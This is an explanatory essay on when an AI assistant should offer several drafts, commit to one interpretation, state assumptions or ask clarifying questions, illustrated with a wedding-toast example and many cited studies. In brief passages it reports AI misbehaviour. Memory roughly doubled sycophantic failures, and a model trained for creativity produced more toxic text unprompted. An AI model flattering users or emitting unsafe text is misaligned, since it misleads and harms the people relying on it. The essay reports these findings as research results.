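Ben could object to how the assistant influenced his choice even though he had no earlier preference for it to override. For example, it might steer him towards a sentimental toast because it writes those most fluently, when he would have dropped that idea on seeing a wider range. A reasonable test is whether he would keep his choice after seeing the main alternatives and learning why the assistant picked the ones it showed him.

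This favours showing short sketches before a full toast, since, as Kim and colleagues note, people find it hard to move away from a complete and polished draft. How much further an assistant should go depends on the stakes. A small nudge towards warmth does Ben little harm if he enjoys giving the toast, but a similar nudge about a medical treatment or a vote could do a great deal of harm. For a toast, the assistant can mention that other approaches exist and make it easy for Ben to reject every sketch.

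## When do several options serve better than one?

Ben finds it easier to react to a draft than to describe one, but he may not need three drafts at once to do that. He could read one toast and say what bothers him before reading the next. Designers also choose between improving one idea and comparing several, and in experiments the people who compared several did better.

### Designing in parallel or in series

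In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) asked 33 people to design a web advertisement for a student-run design magazine. Some had design experience, but none were professionals. Everyone spent ten minutes on each of five trial versions, then made a final one. Everyone also received the same amount of criticism, three statements per version about its theme, layout and details.

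Only the timing of the criticism differed. One group read it after each version. The other group made three versions before reading the criticism of all three, then made two more and read the criticism of those.

The researchers ran the final ads on MySpace for 15 days. Ads by people who had worked in parallel received 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the others. Magazine editors and advertising professionals rated the ads without knowing which group had made them. They gave the parallel group's ads an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the others 21.7. Both differences are statistically significant but modest.

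The parallel group's ads also varied more. But people whose ads varied more did not get more clicks or higher ratings, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the better results. Dow and colleagues suggest that reading criticism of several designs side by side helped people work out what makes an ad succeed. They also suggest that people with only one design take criticism of it personally. Eight of the 17 people who worked in series described the feedback as negative, and nobody in the parallel group did.

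*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports similar benefits in engineering, including more successful designs and less anxiety. Participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so asking users whether they like having several options may not show whether the options help them.

Unlike these designers, Ben has little pride invested in the drafts, because the assistant writes them. The second explanation therefore hardly applies to him, but the first does, because seeing two toasts side by side can show him how a joke or a sincere line changes a speech.

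### One, three or six suggestions

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) describes an experiment in which 156 people each wrote four short emails. As they typed, a language model suggested zero, one, three or six phrases at a time, each up to four words long.

| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish the email | 196 seconds | 188 seconds | 209 seconds | 247 seconds |
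| Suggestion lists from which the writer kept a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Average time to choose a phrase | – | 2.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Chosen phrases that the writer then edited | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Writers who found the number "just right" | – | 34% | 62% | 44% |

Writers more often found a phrase they could use, and less often had to change it, when they had more to choose from. Each extra phrase added about 0.6 seconds to the time they took to choose, but people were significantly slower overall only when they were shown six suggestions. In their comments, 22% of participants mentioned inspiration and 9% said the suggestions helped when they were stuck. The researchers conclude that several suggestions help people come up with ideas but take extra time. A few participants asked for suggestions that differed in meaning rather than wording.

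People who already have ideas may gain less from several options. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model made stories by less creative writers 6.3% more novel and 10.7% more useful, but did not significantly improve stories by more creative writers.

There is little direct evidence on whether one finished AI draft serves people better than several. The closest recent experiment concerns data analysis, where researchers can reasonably analyse the same data in several ways and reach different results. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a question before and after showing them AI-generated analyses. Some people saw one analysis, chosen for its extreme result, while others saw several. Those who saw several moved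 less towards the extreme result but found the task more demanding. Seeing nine analyses brought little benefit over seeing three.

One other result applies to toasts, even though a toast has no true answer for people to drift away from. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, the participants rarely named a specific alternative to the AI's choices. Similarly, someone who receives one earnest toast may ask for a shorter version and never consider a funny one.

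### What a longer list costs

A user can read a four-word phrase in a moment. Reading three complete toasts, each two minutes long when spoken, would take about three minutes, and the user would have to remember the first while reading the third. Three 25-word openings take less than 20 seconds to read.

Longer lists may also make people choose badly, put off choosing, or feel less satisfied with what they chose. Psychologists call this choice overload, but they dispute how large and how common the effect is, because extra options cause trouble in some experiments and not in others. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) reports that people judged designs less well when they saw a large number at once, and recommends that design tools show fewer. Such tools can produce hundreds or thousands of designs, so this is a weak argument against showing three toasts, though a better one against showing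 ten. As the last section mentioned, some people who used DiscoverLLM found even its short lists overwhelming.

The range of options can also influence which one people prefer. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) asked 50 people to pick their favourite from sets of eight posters. When a set ranged from very plain to very busy, people picked one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When all eight posters were similar, they picked one of the same two 34% of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that a wider range of options draws people towards the middle.

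Their comparison is not clear-cut. The similar sets contained four posters in the central style, but the researchers counted only two of them, so the 34% leaves out some people who chose that style. The middle posters may also have been better than the very plain and very busy ones. Still, a user who sees a savage roast, a gentle tease and a tearful tribute may choose the gentle tease partly because it looks moderate next to the other two.

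Showing a single example has a similar problem, which psychologists call fixation, where people stay close to the first solution they see. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reviews experiments in which product developers who had seen existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In another experiment it describes, people borrowed from examples even after researchers told them not to. A polished toast could limit Ben's ideas in the same way. Several contrasting examples may do less harm, since studies cited in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that people had more novel ideas after seeing a diverse set.

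### When the options are near copies

All these benefits depend on the options being different. In the earlier toast calculation, showing one funny sketch and one sentimental sketch was worth 9.2: 10 for the right tone minus 0.8 for reading the sketches.

Suppose instead that both sketches are funny. The assistant learns nothing about tone, so it writes the funny toast, as it would have without asking. The result is worth 10 − 0.4L − 0.8, where L is the loss from a wrong tone. This is always 0.8 less than writing the funny toast at once.

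Suppose the model writes one sketch in each tone with probability d and two funny ones otherwise. Showing the sketches is then worth 9.2 − 0.4L(1 − d), which beats committing only if d is greater than 2/L. When a mistake is serious (L = 6), showing sketches is better only if they include both tones more than a third of the time. When a mistake is easy to fix (L = 1.5), committing is better even if the sketches always include both tones.

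Language models often fail to provide this variety. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from OpenAI's GPT-4, all for new products for college students that would cost less than $50. The students came up with their ideas in 2021, before such models were widely available.

To measure variety, the researchers used a program that turns each idea into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the embeddings of every pair of ideas in a set. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have little in common. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. The students' ideas scored 0.773, while GPT-4's scored 0.585 with a plain prompt and 0.572 when the prompt included examples of good ideas.

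Individually, GPT-4's ideas were better than the students'. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. The students' ideas tended to be less popular the less they resembled anything GPT-4 had proposed. So a model's typical idea may please most people, as a typical toast does. But extra options are little help to a user with different taste, because the second and third toasts will probably resemble the first.

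Embeddings can exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than models' ideas. Deng and colleagues found that two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both had sensors and an app. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for this by having a model rewrite every idea, and 80% to 90% of the gap remained.

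Deng and colleagues instead sorted fitness product ideas by purpose, the psychological need they met, and type of product. For example, a portable dumbbell for holidays counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. These categories allow 810 combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 of them, and 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o covered 89. People's ideas were therefore more varied even when differences in wording were ignored.

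### Why a model repeats itself

One of two causes that Deng and colleagues identify is that every session with a model starts from the same place. People know different things, so a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product idea might think of a hiking app that follows migrating birds. A language model learns from millions of writers but combines what it learns into a single set of probabilities. Developers then train it on the pooled preferences of many raters, which favours responses that most raters like.

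The other cause is fixation within a session. A model produces each word based on the text so far, so if its first idea is a device that tracks progress, its next ideas are likely to be progress trackers too.

Comparing first ideas alone separates the two causes. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so the GPT-5.6 Sol sessions began in almost the same way. After the first idea, people and GPT-4o each added about one new category per idea. Fixation therefore affected people and GPT-4o equally, and people's advantage came from their different starting points.

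Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to get a different kind of toast. When Terwiesch and colleagues collected ideas from GPT-4o one at a time in separate sessions, the diversity score was 0.452, compared with 0.679 when the model wrote long lists. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) recommends regenerating an unsatisfactory response, because chance accounts for 11% to 34% of the variation in creative output. The two findings are compatible, since a second toast can be better than the first without being a different kind of toast.

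Using a different model adds less variety than one might expect. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and many language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Terwiesch and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they mixed product ideas from four companies' models. The mixture scored 0.763 for variety, close to the 0.773 for students' ideas. But the most varied of the four models scored 0.756 on its own, so much of the benefit came from including models whose ideas were already varied.

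### Prompts that make options differ

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested several ways of getting more varied ideas from GPT-4o:

| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting short ideas and revising them to differ | 0.698 |
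| GPT-4o, with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

A persona is a short description of someone whose perspective the model should take, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. A design constraint might require the product to fold flat enough to fit in an envelope. Both give the model a different starting point that is relevant to the task. A sonnet, which has nothing to do with college products, helped much less.

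Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model made many of them bolder in the same way, by adding a scent to the product. It revised each idea separately, so nothing stopped it from repeating the same change. The drafting method works better because the model writes short versions, compares them, and makes them differ before writing them out in full. For the toast, "make these three openings different from each other" is probably a better instruction than "make each opening more original".

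Deng and colleagues combined personas with this drafting method. Over 83 sessions of ten ideas each, GPT-4o covered 240 combinations of categories, while 83 people covered 196. Ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, produced more varied ideas than personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, although the difference was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol. The drafting method did not make people's ideas more varied when they followed it themselves.

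Personas are harder to use for a toast because the speaker has to sound like themselves. Drafts in the voices of a nurse, a politician and a birdwatcher might change the voice the user wants to keep. Deng and colleagues also leave open how the extra variety from personas relates to an idea's novelty, feasibility and usefulness.

A more direct method is to decide in advance how the options should differ. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) has the model propose broad directions for a task and then write the same number of candidates for each. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* describes an earlier system by Suh and colleagues that listed ways poems can differ, such as mood and tone, and then wrote poems that varied in those ways.

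*FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to keep a long list readable. When asked how to clean laundry with less water, the system produces 50 ideas in ten named categories, so the user can compare approaches before reading individual ideas. In a test with 20 professionals, experts judged the ideas developed with FlexMind better than those developed with ChatGPT. The categories may not be the reason for this result, because FlexMind also helps users find and fix weaknesses in their ideas.

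For the toast, an assistant could use this method in four steps:

1. List the ways in which wedding toasts differ, such as tone, length, subject and the amount of storytelling.
2. Cross out anything the user has specified or the assistant can safely assume.
3. Choose the remaining difference that matters most to the result.
4. Write one short opening for each main possibility, keeping length and quality about the same.

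The user's choice is easier to interpret when the options differ in only one respect. If the only funny opening is also the shortest and best written, the assistant can't tell why the user picked it.

Prompting a model for several answers, each with an estimated probability, can also bring out less likely ones. The assistant could then show a likely toast and a less likely one instead of two likely ones. It should treat the probabilities as rough, since they can be unreliable, as they were in the diagnosis experiment by Dong and colleagues.

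### Training a model to be less predictable

Developers can also change the model itself. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, modified DPO, the training method that Kim and colleagues used for DiscoverLLM. Ordinary DPO gives every pair of preferred and rejected responses equal weight, so the model can learn to produce safe, popular responses. In the modified version, a pair counts for more if the preferred response is creative:

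weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the λ values to decide how much each one matters. The scores describe the preferred response:

- Diversity is its average difference in meaning from the other preferred responses to the same prompt.
- Novelty compares the range of meanings among its words with the range in those other responses.
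- Surprise is higher when another language model finds the text less probable.
- Quality is the score from a reward model.

Suppose people preferred a strange toast to a dull one in one pair, and a conventional toast to a clumsy one in another. The strange toast scores 0.8 for diversity and 0.5 for quality, and the conventional one scores 0.2 and 0.9. If only diversity counts, the first pair has four times the weight of the second. Adding quality to diversity in equal measure makes the weights 1.3 and 1.1, which pushes the model much less toward strange toasts.

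The researchers trained two small open models on 42,058 pairs of responses people had written for creativity tests. On new prompts, including requests for poems, the trained models scored higher for novelty, diversity and surprise than GPT-4o and other commercial models of the time, without a considerable drop in quality. Also training for quality raised quality but reduced the other scores. These results partly reflect the scoring method, because the researchers used the same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise in training and testing.

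Two other tests are less circular. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people judged the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than every model it was compared with, including GPT-4o. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse. On NoveltyBench, an outside test that includes creative writing and matters of opinion, the trained models achieved the highest novelty scores to date, but a model that had only learned to imitate good responses scored higher for quality.

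Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce toxic or unsafe text, even when nobody asked for it. This would make an assistant risky to use for a wedding speech.

None of the four scores measures whether a difference matters to the user. Three toasts with unusual metaphors could all be sentimental and still score well. Training can widen the range of toasts a model is likely to write, but the assistant still has to decide which differences to show.

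### Two sets of three toasts

Suppose the user has mentioned that the couple are called Maya and Tom. An assistant that simply writes three openings might produce these:

- "Good evening, everyone. I have known Maya all her life, and I have never seen her happier than she is tonight."
- "Welcome, friends and family. I've watched my sister grow up, and today she is absolutely glowing."
- "Hello, everybody. In all my years as Maya's sibling, I have never seen her smile like this."

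The three options are worded differently, but all are sincere, begin with how long the speaker has known Maya, and go on to say how happy she looks. If Ben picks the second, the assistant learns that he prefers "glowing" to "smile". If he dislikes all three, he still doesn't know what else the assistant could have offered.

A better set varies what the toast sets out to do:

- **Tease Maya:** "Maya made me promise to keep this short and not to mention her driving. I can keep it short."
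- **Thank Maya:** "I have needed my sister many times, and I have never had to ask her twice."
- **Welcome Tom:** "Tom, you came to dinner once and never really left. Tonight we'd like to make that official."

Each opening leads to a different speech, so Ben's choice decides much of what follows. He can replace the driving and the dinner with true details. None of the three is halfway between the other two, so he is less likely to pick one just because it looks moderate.

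The labels let Ben compare the openings at a glance. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends brief descriptions when options look similar, and advises designers to offer few options and put the most likely one first. That order helps a user in a hurry, but it could nudge Ben toward the first opening, since the people writing emails chose the first of three phrases almost twice as often as the third. The assistant can reduce that risk by saying that the order isn't a ranking, or by varying it.

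How the options should differ depends on what the user has already said. If Anna asks for dry humour, three jokes about different subjects would be more useful than a choice between teasing and thanking, which would ignore her request. If Ben rejects all three openings, the assistant shouldn't write three more of the same kinds. He may be happy with any of these approaches but dislike speeches that open with a clever line. If so, the next set should vary how the toast begins.

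## When should an assistant commit to one interpretation?

A set of openings suits Ben but not Carla. Even a user who cares about the result may prefer one good toast to a choice of three, and at least one famous designer thought clients should get one good option rather than several.

### One logo for Steve Jobs

When Steve Jobs asked the graphic designer Paul Rand for a few logo options for NeXT, his second company, Rand refused. In a 1993 interview quoted in The Marginalian's *Steve Jobs on Working with Legendary Designer Paul Rand* (2010), Jobs recalls Rand saying that he would solve the problem as well as he knew how, and that Jobs would pay him whether or not he used the solution. Rand said that if Jobs wanted options, he could talk to other people.

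Rand gives his reasons in *The Politics of Design*, an essay on paulrand.design. A designer discards many ideas to produce one good one, and Rand thinks this sorting is the designer's job. He writes that designers who volunteer a batch of layouts do so out of uncertainty or fear, and that they turn the client into a referee. He allows that a skilful designer can produce a reasonable number of good ideas when there is a genuine need.

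Rand's clients still learned why he had chosen a design. Mason (1971), in *How Paul Rand Presents Trade-Mark Designs to Clients*, describes booklets of 20 to 40 pages that went to as many as 100 executives. They usually opened with the reasoning behind the trademark and then showed it in use, from business cards to outdoor signs. The booklets didn't always persuade the client. Ford never used the updated trademark that Rand presented in a 1966 booklet.

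Some of Rand's argument applies to AI. An assistant can write several wedding toasts and show only the best, which saves the user from reading them all. His complaint about wasted labour matters less, because another toast takes seconds to write. The biggest difference is that Rand's clients hired him for his taste, and few people choose an assistant for its taste in speeches.

### What a single draft offers

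In the earlier calculation, committing was the best response when the user lost less than 2 points out of 10 from a wrong tone. A short toast probably meets that condition, because the user can ask for a new one in a single sentence. Reading a draft also helps the user notice issues that nobody thought to raise. Anna may not know that she dislikes quotations in speeches until she sees one in hers.

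Committing can also preserve a strong choice that a compromise would lose. Suppose the assistant is unsure about the tone and writes a toast that is half funny and half sentimental, which is worth 7 to every user. With the earlier probabilities, a fully funny toast is worth 7.6 on average when a mistake is serious and 9.4 when revision is easy, so it is better in both cases. The value of 7 is invented, and plenty of good toasts mix jokes with sentiment. But a toast with a clear tone is also easier to correct, because a user can reply "fewer jokes", while someone who finds the mixture dull may not know what to ask for.

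All this assumes that the user reads the draft before anything is done with it. An assistant that also sends messages should be more careful. OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), gives the example of a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex.

### Learning a style from writing samples

An assistant can often improve its guess without asking. The request may contain clues. A user who asks for "a toast for my sister's wedding, and she'll kill me if I cry" probably doesn't want a tearful tribute. If the user has shared earlier speeches or emails, the assistant can study those too.

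Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, developed a method for this called PROSE. It works with any capable language model and needs no further training:

1. The model attempts a task that the user has already done, such as writing an email from the same notes.
2. It compares its version with the user's and writes a description of the user's preferences that would explain the differences.
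3. It tries the task again using that description, compares again and revises the description, for up to five rounds.
4. It splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and scores each from −2 to 2 on how well the user's other relevant samples support it. It drops those with a low average.

The researchers tested PROSE on emails and article summaries, using GPT-4o to simulate users with hidden preferences. On a scale where 0 means writing with no knowledge of the user and 100 means writing with the true preferences in the prompt, PROSE scored about 73, and CIPHER, an earlier method that infers a description in one step, scored about 40. Putting the user's samples in the prompt scored about 84, and combining the samples with PROSE's description scored about 88.

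For a single toast, pasting in two old speeches gets most of the benefit. The samples helped most with format, such as writing in the style of a tweet, and the descriptions helped most with tone. The user can also read and edit a description, and it takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the samples do.

Sixteen people compared some of the texts. They preferred the combined method to samples alone 69% of the time and to CIPHER 92% of the time, though the texts were written for simulated users, not for them. The hidden preferences were also deliberately unlike a model's normal style, so real people's habits may be harder to spot. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues add that inferring someone's preferences can invade their privacy, so developers should do it only with explicit consent.

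Samples of one kind of writing may also be a poor guide to another. Anna's emails to her colleagues could be brisk and dry even if she wants to be openly affectionate at the wedding.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Many assistants now remember past conversations. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiling to Synthesis*, tested whether models can use this memory when a request doesn't mention it. In their example, a user who loves spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks the assistant to order dinner. A typical assistant orders something spicy, even though it can recall the operation if asked.

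Their benchmark, IBA-Bench, has 6,962 tasks based on 400 invented people. These people's histories reveal preferences through behaviour, such as repeatedly shortening long drafts, and only about one exchange in a hundred is relevant to the task. Each task has hidden requirements. Three models judge which of them the result meets, and the score is the average percentage met.

Most models searched the history for relevant passages and then did the task. GPT-5.1 scored 69.2 overall and DeepSeek-V3.2 66.9. The researchers' system, IBA-Agent, searches for several kinds of evidence, such as past complaints and habits, and plans how to apply what it finds before writing. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score to 81.9 and its score on writing and design tasks from 68.1 to 86.7.

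Every model was better at stating a user's preference than at applying it, and every model did worse with preferences that had changed. In one writing task, the user had recently started to prefer openings with a personal story, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still opened with an opinion, which the user used to like. IBA-Agent got this right. Both systems missed another user's switch from three meals a day to four. Models usually improved with two relevant clues but often got worse with three. GPT-5.1 generated all the histories, so the benchmark may not reflect how real people reveal or change their preferences.

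### When memory misleads

A remembered preference can be accurate but wrong for the current request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. A memory system may retrieve the preference because it and the request both concern sound. *PairPref* (2026) tests judgement about when a preference applies by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation.

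*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes two further problems. An old preference can still influence an answer after the model has recognised a newer one, and a model can apply one person's preference to other people or to a shared decision. The second problem is especially relevant to a toast, because the couple and sixty guests will hear it too. Anna's taste for dry humour is little evidence of what the groom's grandparents will enjoy. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) counts it as a failure when an assistant brings up sensitive information in the wrong setting. An assistant would fail in this way if it mentioned an illness that the sister had kept private.

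Memory can also make an assistant too agreeable. In tests described in *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to roughly 37.5–44.9% with it.

The toast calculation shows how much harm a misleading memory can do. Suppose the assistant remembers writing a funny speech for this user and raises its estimate that the user wants a funny toast from 0.6 to 0.9. If a serious mistake reduces the value by 6, committing now appears to be worth 9.4, slightly more than the 9.2 for showing sketches. But if the speech was for a colleague's retirement and the true probability is only 0.5, committing is worth 7. The assistant can limit the damage by naming its evidence: "I've kept this dry, like the retirement speech in May."

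In principle, an assistant could also remember how each person likes to be helped, giving Ben sketches and asking Carla no questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on such preferences and found little gain. Those that searched past conversations did no better than having no memory. One that kept notes in files did better but applied preferences where they didn't belong. Even when given the correct preference, models often interacted in their usual way.

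### Whose taste fills the gap?

When an assistant has no evidence about the user, its interpretation depends on its model's habits. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied these habits by asking six commercial models to plan stories. The models saw 200 short requirements in random order and picked 20. The 200 requirements were divided equally among events, characters, settings and style, which includes tone, sentence structure and point of view.

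Across 2,880 runs, the models picked style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements. They picked about seven requirements on style, five on setting, and four each on events and characters, whereas a model with no preference would have picked about five of each. Within style, they favoured general tone and mood over imitating a particular author. They preferred cities, the connected present day and changes for the better, and they avoided mythical places.

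When told to be creative, the models still emphasized style, but their choices shifted from events and characters towards settings, often surreal ones. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models choose the typical over the particular and treat surface strangeness as creativity.

Models may choose style requirements because they can carry them out well. The researchers checked this with GPT-4.1, the model that leaned most towards style. It picked 11% fewer style requirements when asked what would be easiest to carry out than when asked what would make the best story, so ease alone doesn't explain the preference. The experiment only measured choices from a list, though, and the same models might write stories with a different balance.

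If toasts follow the same pattern, an assistant that silently picks a default would write a toast that is polished and warm but includes little of what happened between the speaker and the sister. This weakens the artistic case for committing. Rand could defend a single logo because he had a particular idea, but a model's first idea is often close to what it would give everyone else.

If six in ten people want a funny toast and the assistant always writes one, the other four are disappointed every time. No single user can see this pattern, because each receives only one toast. Choosing the tone at random in the same proportions would spread the disappointment but increase it overall, because the toast would suit 52% of users instead of 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It makes more sense to vary things that most users have no view on, such as whether the toast opens with a scene or a promise,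 and to use evidence about the user to decide the rest.

### How to state an assumption

A stated assumption works best when it covers something the user might want changed and makes the change easy to request, as in "I've assumed you want to tease her a little; tell me if you'd rather be sincere." A note such as "I've made some assumptions about tone and length" is too vague to help the user request a change, and a list of nine assumptions would make the one that matters hard to find. Like a question, the note should go above the draft.

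But stating assumptions may make users overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check answers that an AI agent had found on the web. For half of the answers, the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this display and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the display and 73% without it. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it.

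The display also put green check marks next to requirements the agent had classed as met, so the assumptions may not have caused the problem. Three participants disagreed with some assumptions and said they would have changed them for a task of their own, which is how the technique should work. A note about tone is useful to Anna, but she should still check the names.

Stating an assumption helps only when the user replies, because it does not improve the draft itself. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave them to three AI research tools, with nobody available to correct the tools' guesses. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that gave no sign that details were missing, probably because the tools stated assumptions mainly when the intended question was hardest to guess.

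### When an answer comes too late

In a long task, the assistant may do a lot of work before the user can reply. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They used 84 task variants, each missing some information, from three benchmarks covering tool use, office work and software repair. They supplied the missing information after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of steps. In other runs, the agent had the full request from the start or never got the information. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs.

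The researchers divided the missing information into four kinds: the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), constraints (rules to follow) and context. They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent did more work that depended on it:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depend on the missing information. If C(t) is 0.6, an answer can be worth at most 40% of its starting value. Answers about the goal should lose value faster than answers about a particular data source, because nearly every step depends on the goal and only some depend on the source.

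The tool-use tasks fitted this prediction best. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
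| Context | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it after 70% of the work was done did not help. Information about the input lost its value more gradually. The constraint row is not very informative because even the full request rarely led to success. The context row covers only five combinations of task and model.

Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. In software repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. In the office tasks, agents mostly failed even with the full request, so it made little difference when they learned the goal. An answer after the midpoint was worse than none in only a few cells of the results, although Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that this is true of any such answer. Wasted work grew with delay on all three benchmarks. In the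 office tasks, the share of earlier steps that an agent with the full request would not have taken rose from 0% to 22%.

The researchers also ran 300 office sessions in which agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none, although the prompt warned that critical information might be missing. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, a question about the goal had lost most of its benefit. Newer models have replaced all three.

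### A toast and a 40-page report

Suppose another user asks for a 40-page report on school meals and doesn't say whether it should be about cost or nutrition. Its 16,000 words take about an hour to read, compared with a minute for the toast. If the assistant has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong subject, a user who reads to the end wastes about 25 minutes on average, so a question that takes a minute to answer is well worth asking.

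The user may also be slow to notice the mistake. When Wen and colleagues removed all the key details from research questions, scores for covering what the user needed fell by 26% to 65%, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. One of the original questions was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the resulting report was reasonable but mainly about bleeding in the lungs.

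| | Toast | 40-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | Fine for Carla; Anna may not realise she could have had another tone | Risky, because good citations can hide a wrong subject |
| Stated assumption | Anna corrects it in half a sentence | Useful before the research starts; at the end it only explains the mistake |
| Draft followed by one question | Good when the tone is uncertain, and gives Ben something to react to | Too late with a full draft; good with a one-page outline |

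For the toast, the assistant should by default write a short draft and state one assumption, or ask one question with the draft if it has little idea of the tone. For the report, it should settle the subject first, by asking directly or by showing an outline. It can ask which year's budget to use once it has seen what data exist, preferably in the first half of the work. Questions about format can usually wait, since removing users' preferences about the answer generally hurt results the least in Wen and colleagues' tests.

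If the user has gone to lunch, the assistant can state its assumption at the start and begin with the material both versions of the report need, such as how many children eat school meals and who provides them. It can leave the chapters that depend on the user's answer until the user is back.

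## How can an assistant be trained to ask well?

To follow this advice, an assistant has to judge which requests need a question. The VagueBench results suggest that prompting does little to teach that judgement. Developers can instead reward good questions in training. This is difficult because a question helps only after the user has answered it and the assistant has used the answer.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

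Suppose a rater who compares replies for a reward model has to choose between a finished toast and the question "Should it be funny or sincere?" The rater can see that the finished toast is competent, but never sees the toast that would have followed the question. A reward model trained on many such choices will probably learn to score questions below answers.

The rater also loses nothing if the toast for the sister's wedding has the wrong tone, though the user might lose a good deal, so L is close to zero for the person whose judgement counts.

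*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that assistants rarely ask because they are trained on ratings of single replies, which favour answers over questions. One of its experiments supports part of this. The researchers took three small models that had learned to write clarifying questions and trained them further, ranking their questions with a reward model built from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The extra training hardly improved the answers of two models and helped the third only a little. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which question is best, although this experiment did not test whether they favour answers over questions.

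### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Their remedy, which they call a double-turn preference, was to delay the rating by one exchange. They used short factual questions for which different people had accepted different answers, and treated each accepted answer as a separate simulated user. The model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A language model then replied to each clarifying question on behalf of each user, and another model used the reply to give a final answer. The score of a clarifying question was the share of users who got the answer they expected, and ties went to the direct answer.

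Suppose five people send the toast request, three wanting a funny toast and two a sincere one. Writing a funny toast without asking satisfies three of them, so it scores 0.6. Asking "Funny or sincere?" scores 1 if everyone can answer. Asking "Will you speak before or after dinner?" scores only 0.6, because the assistant would still write a funny toast for all five. That ties with answering directly, and the direct answer wins ties.

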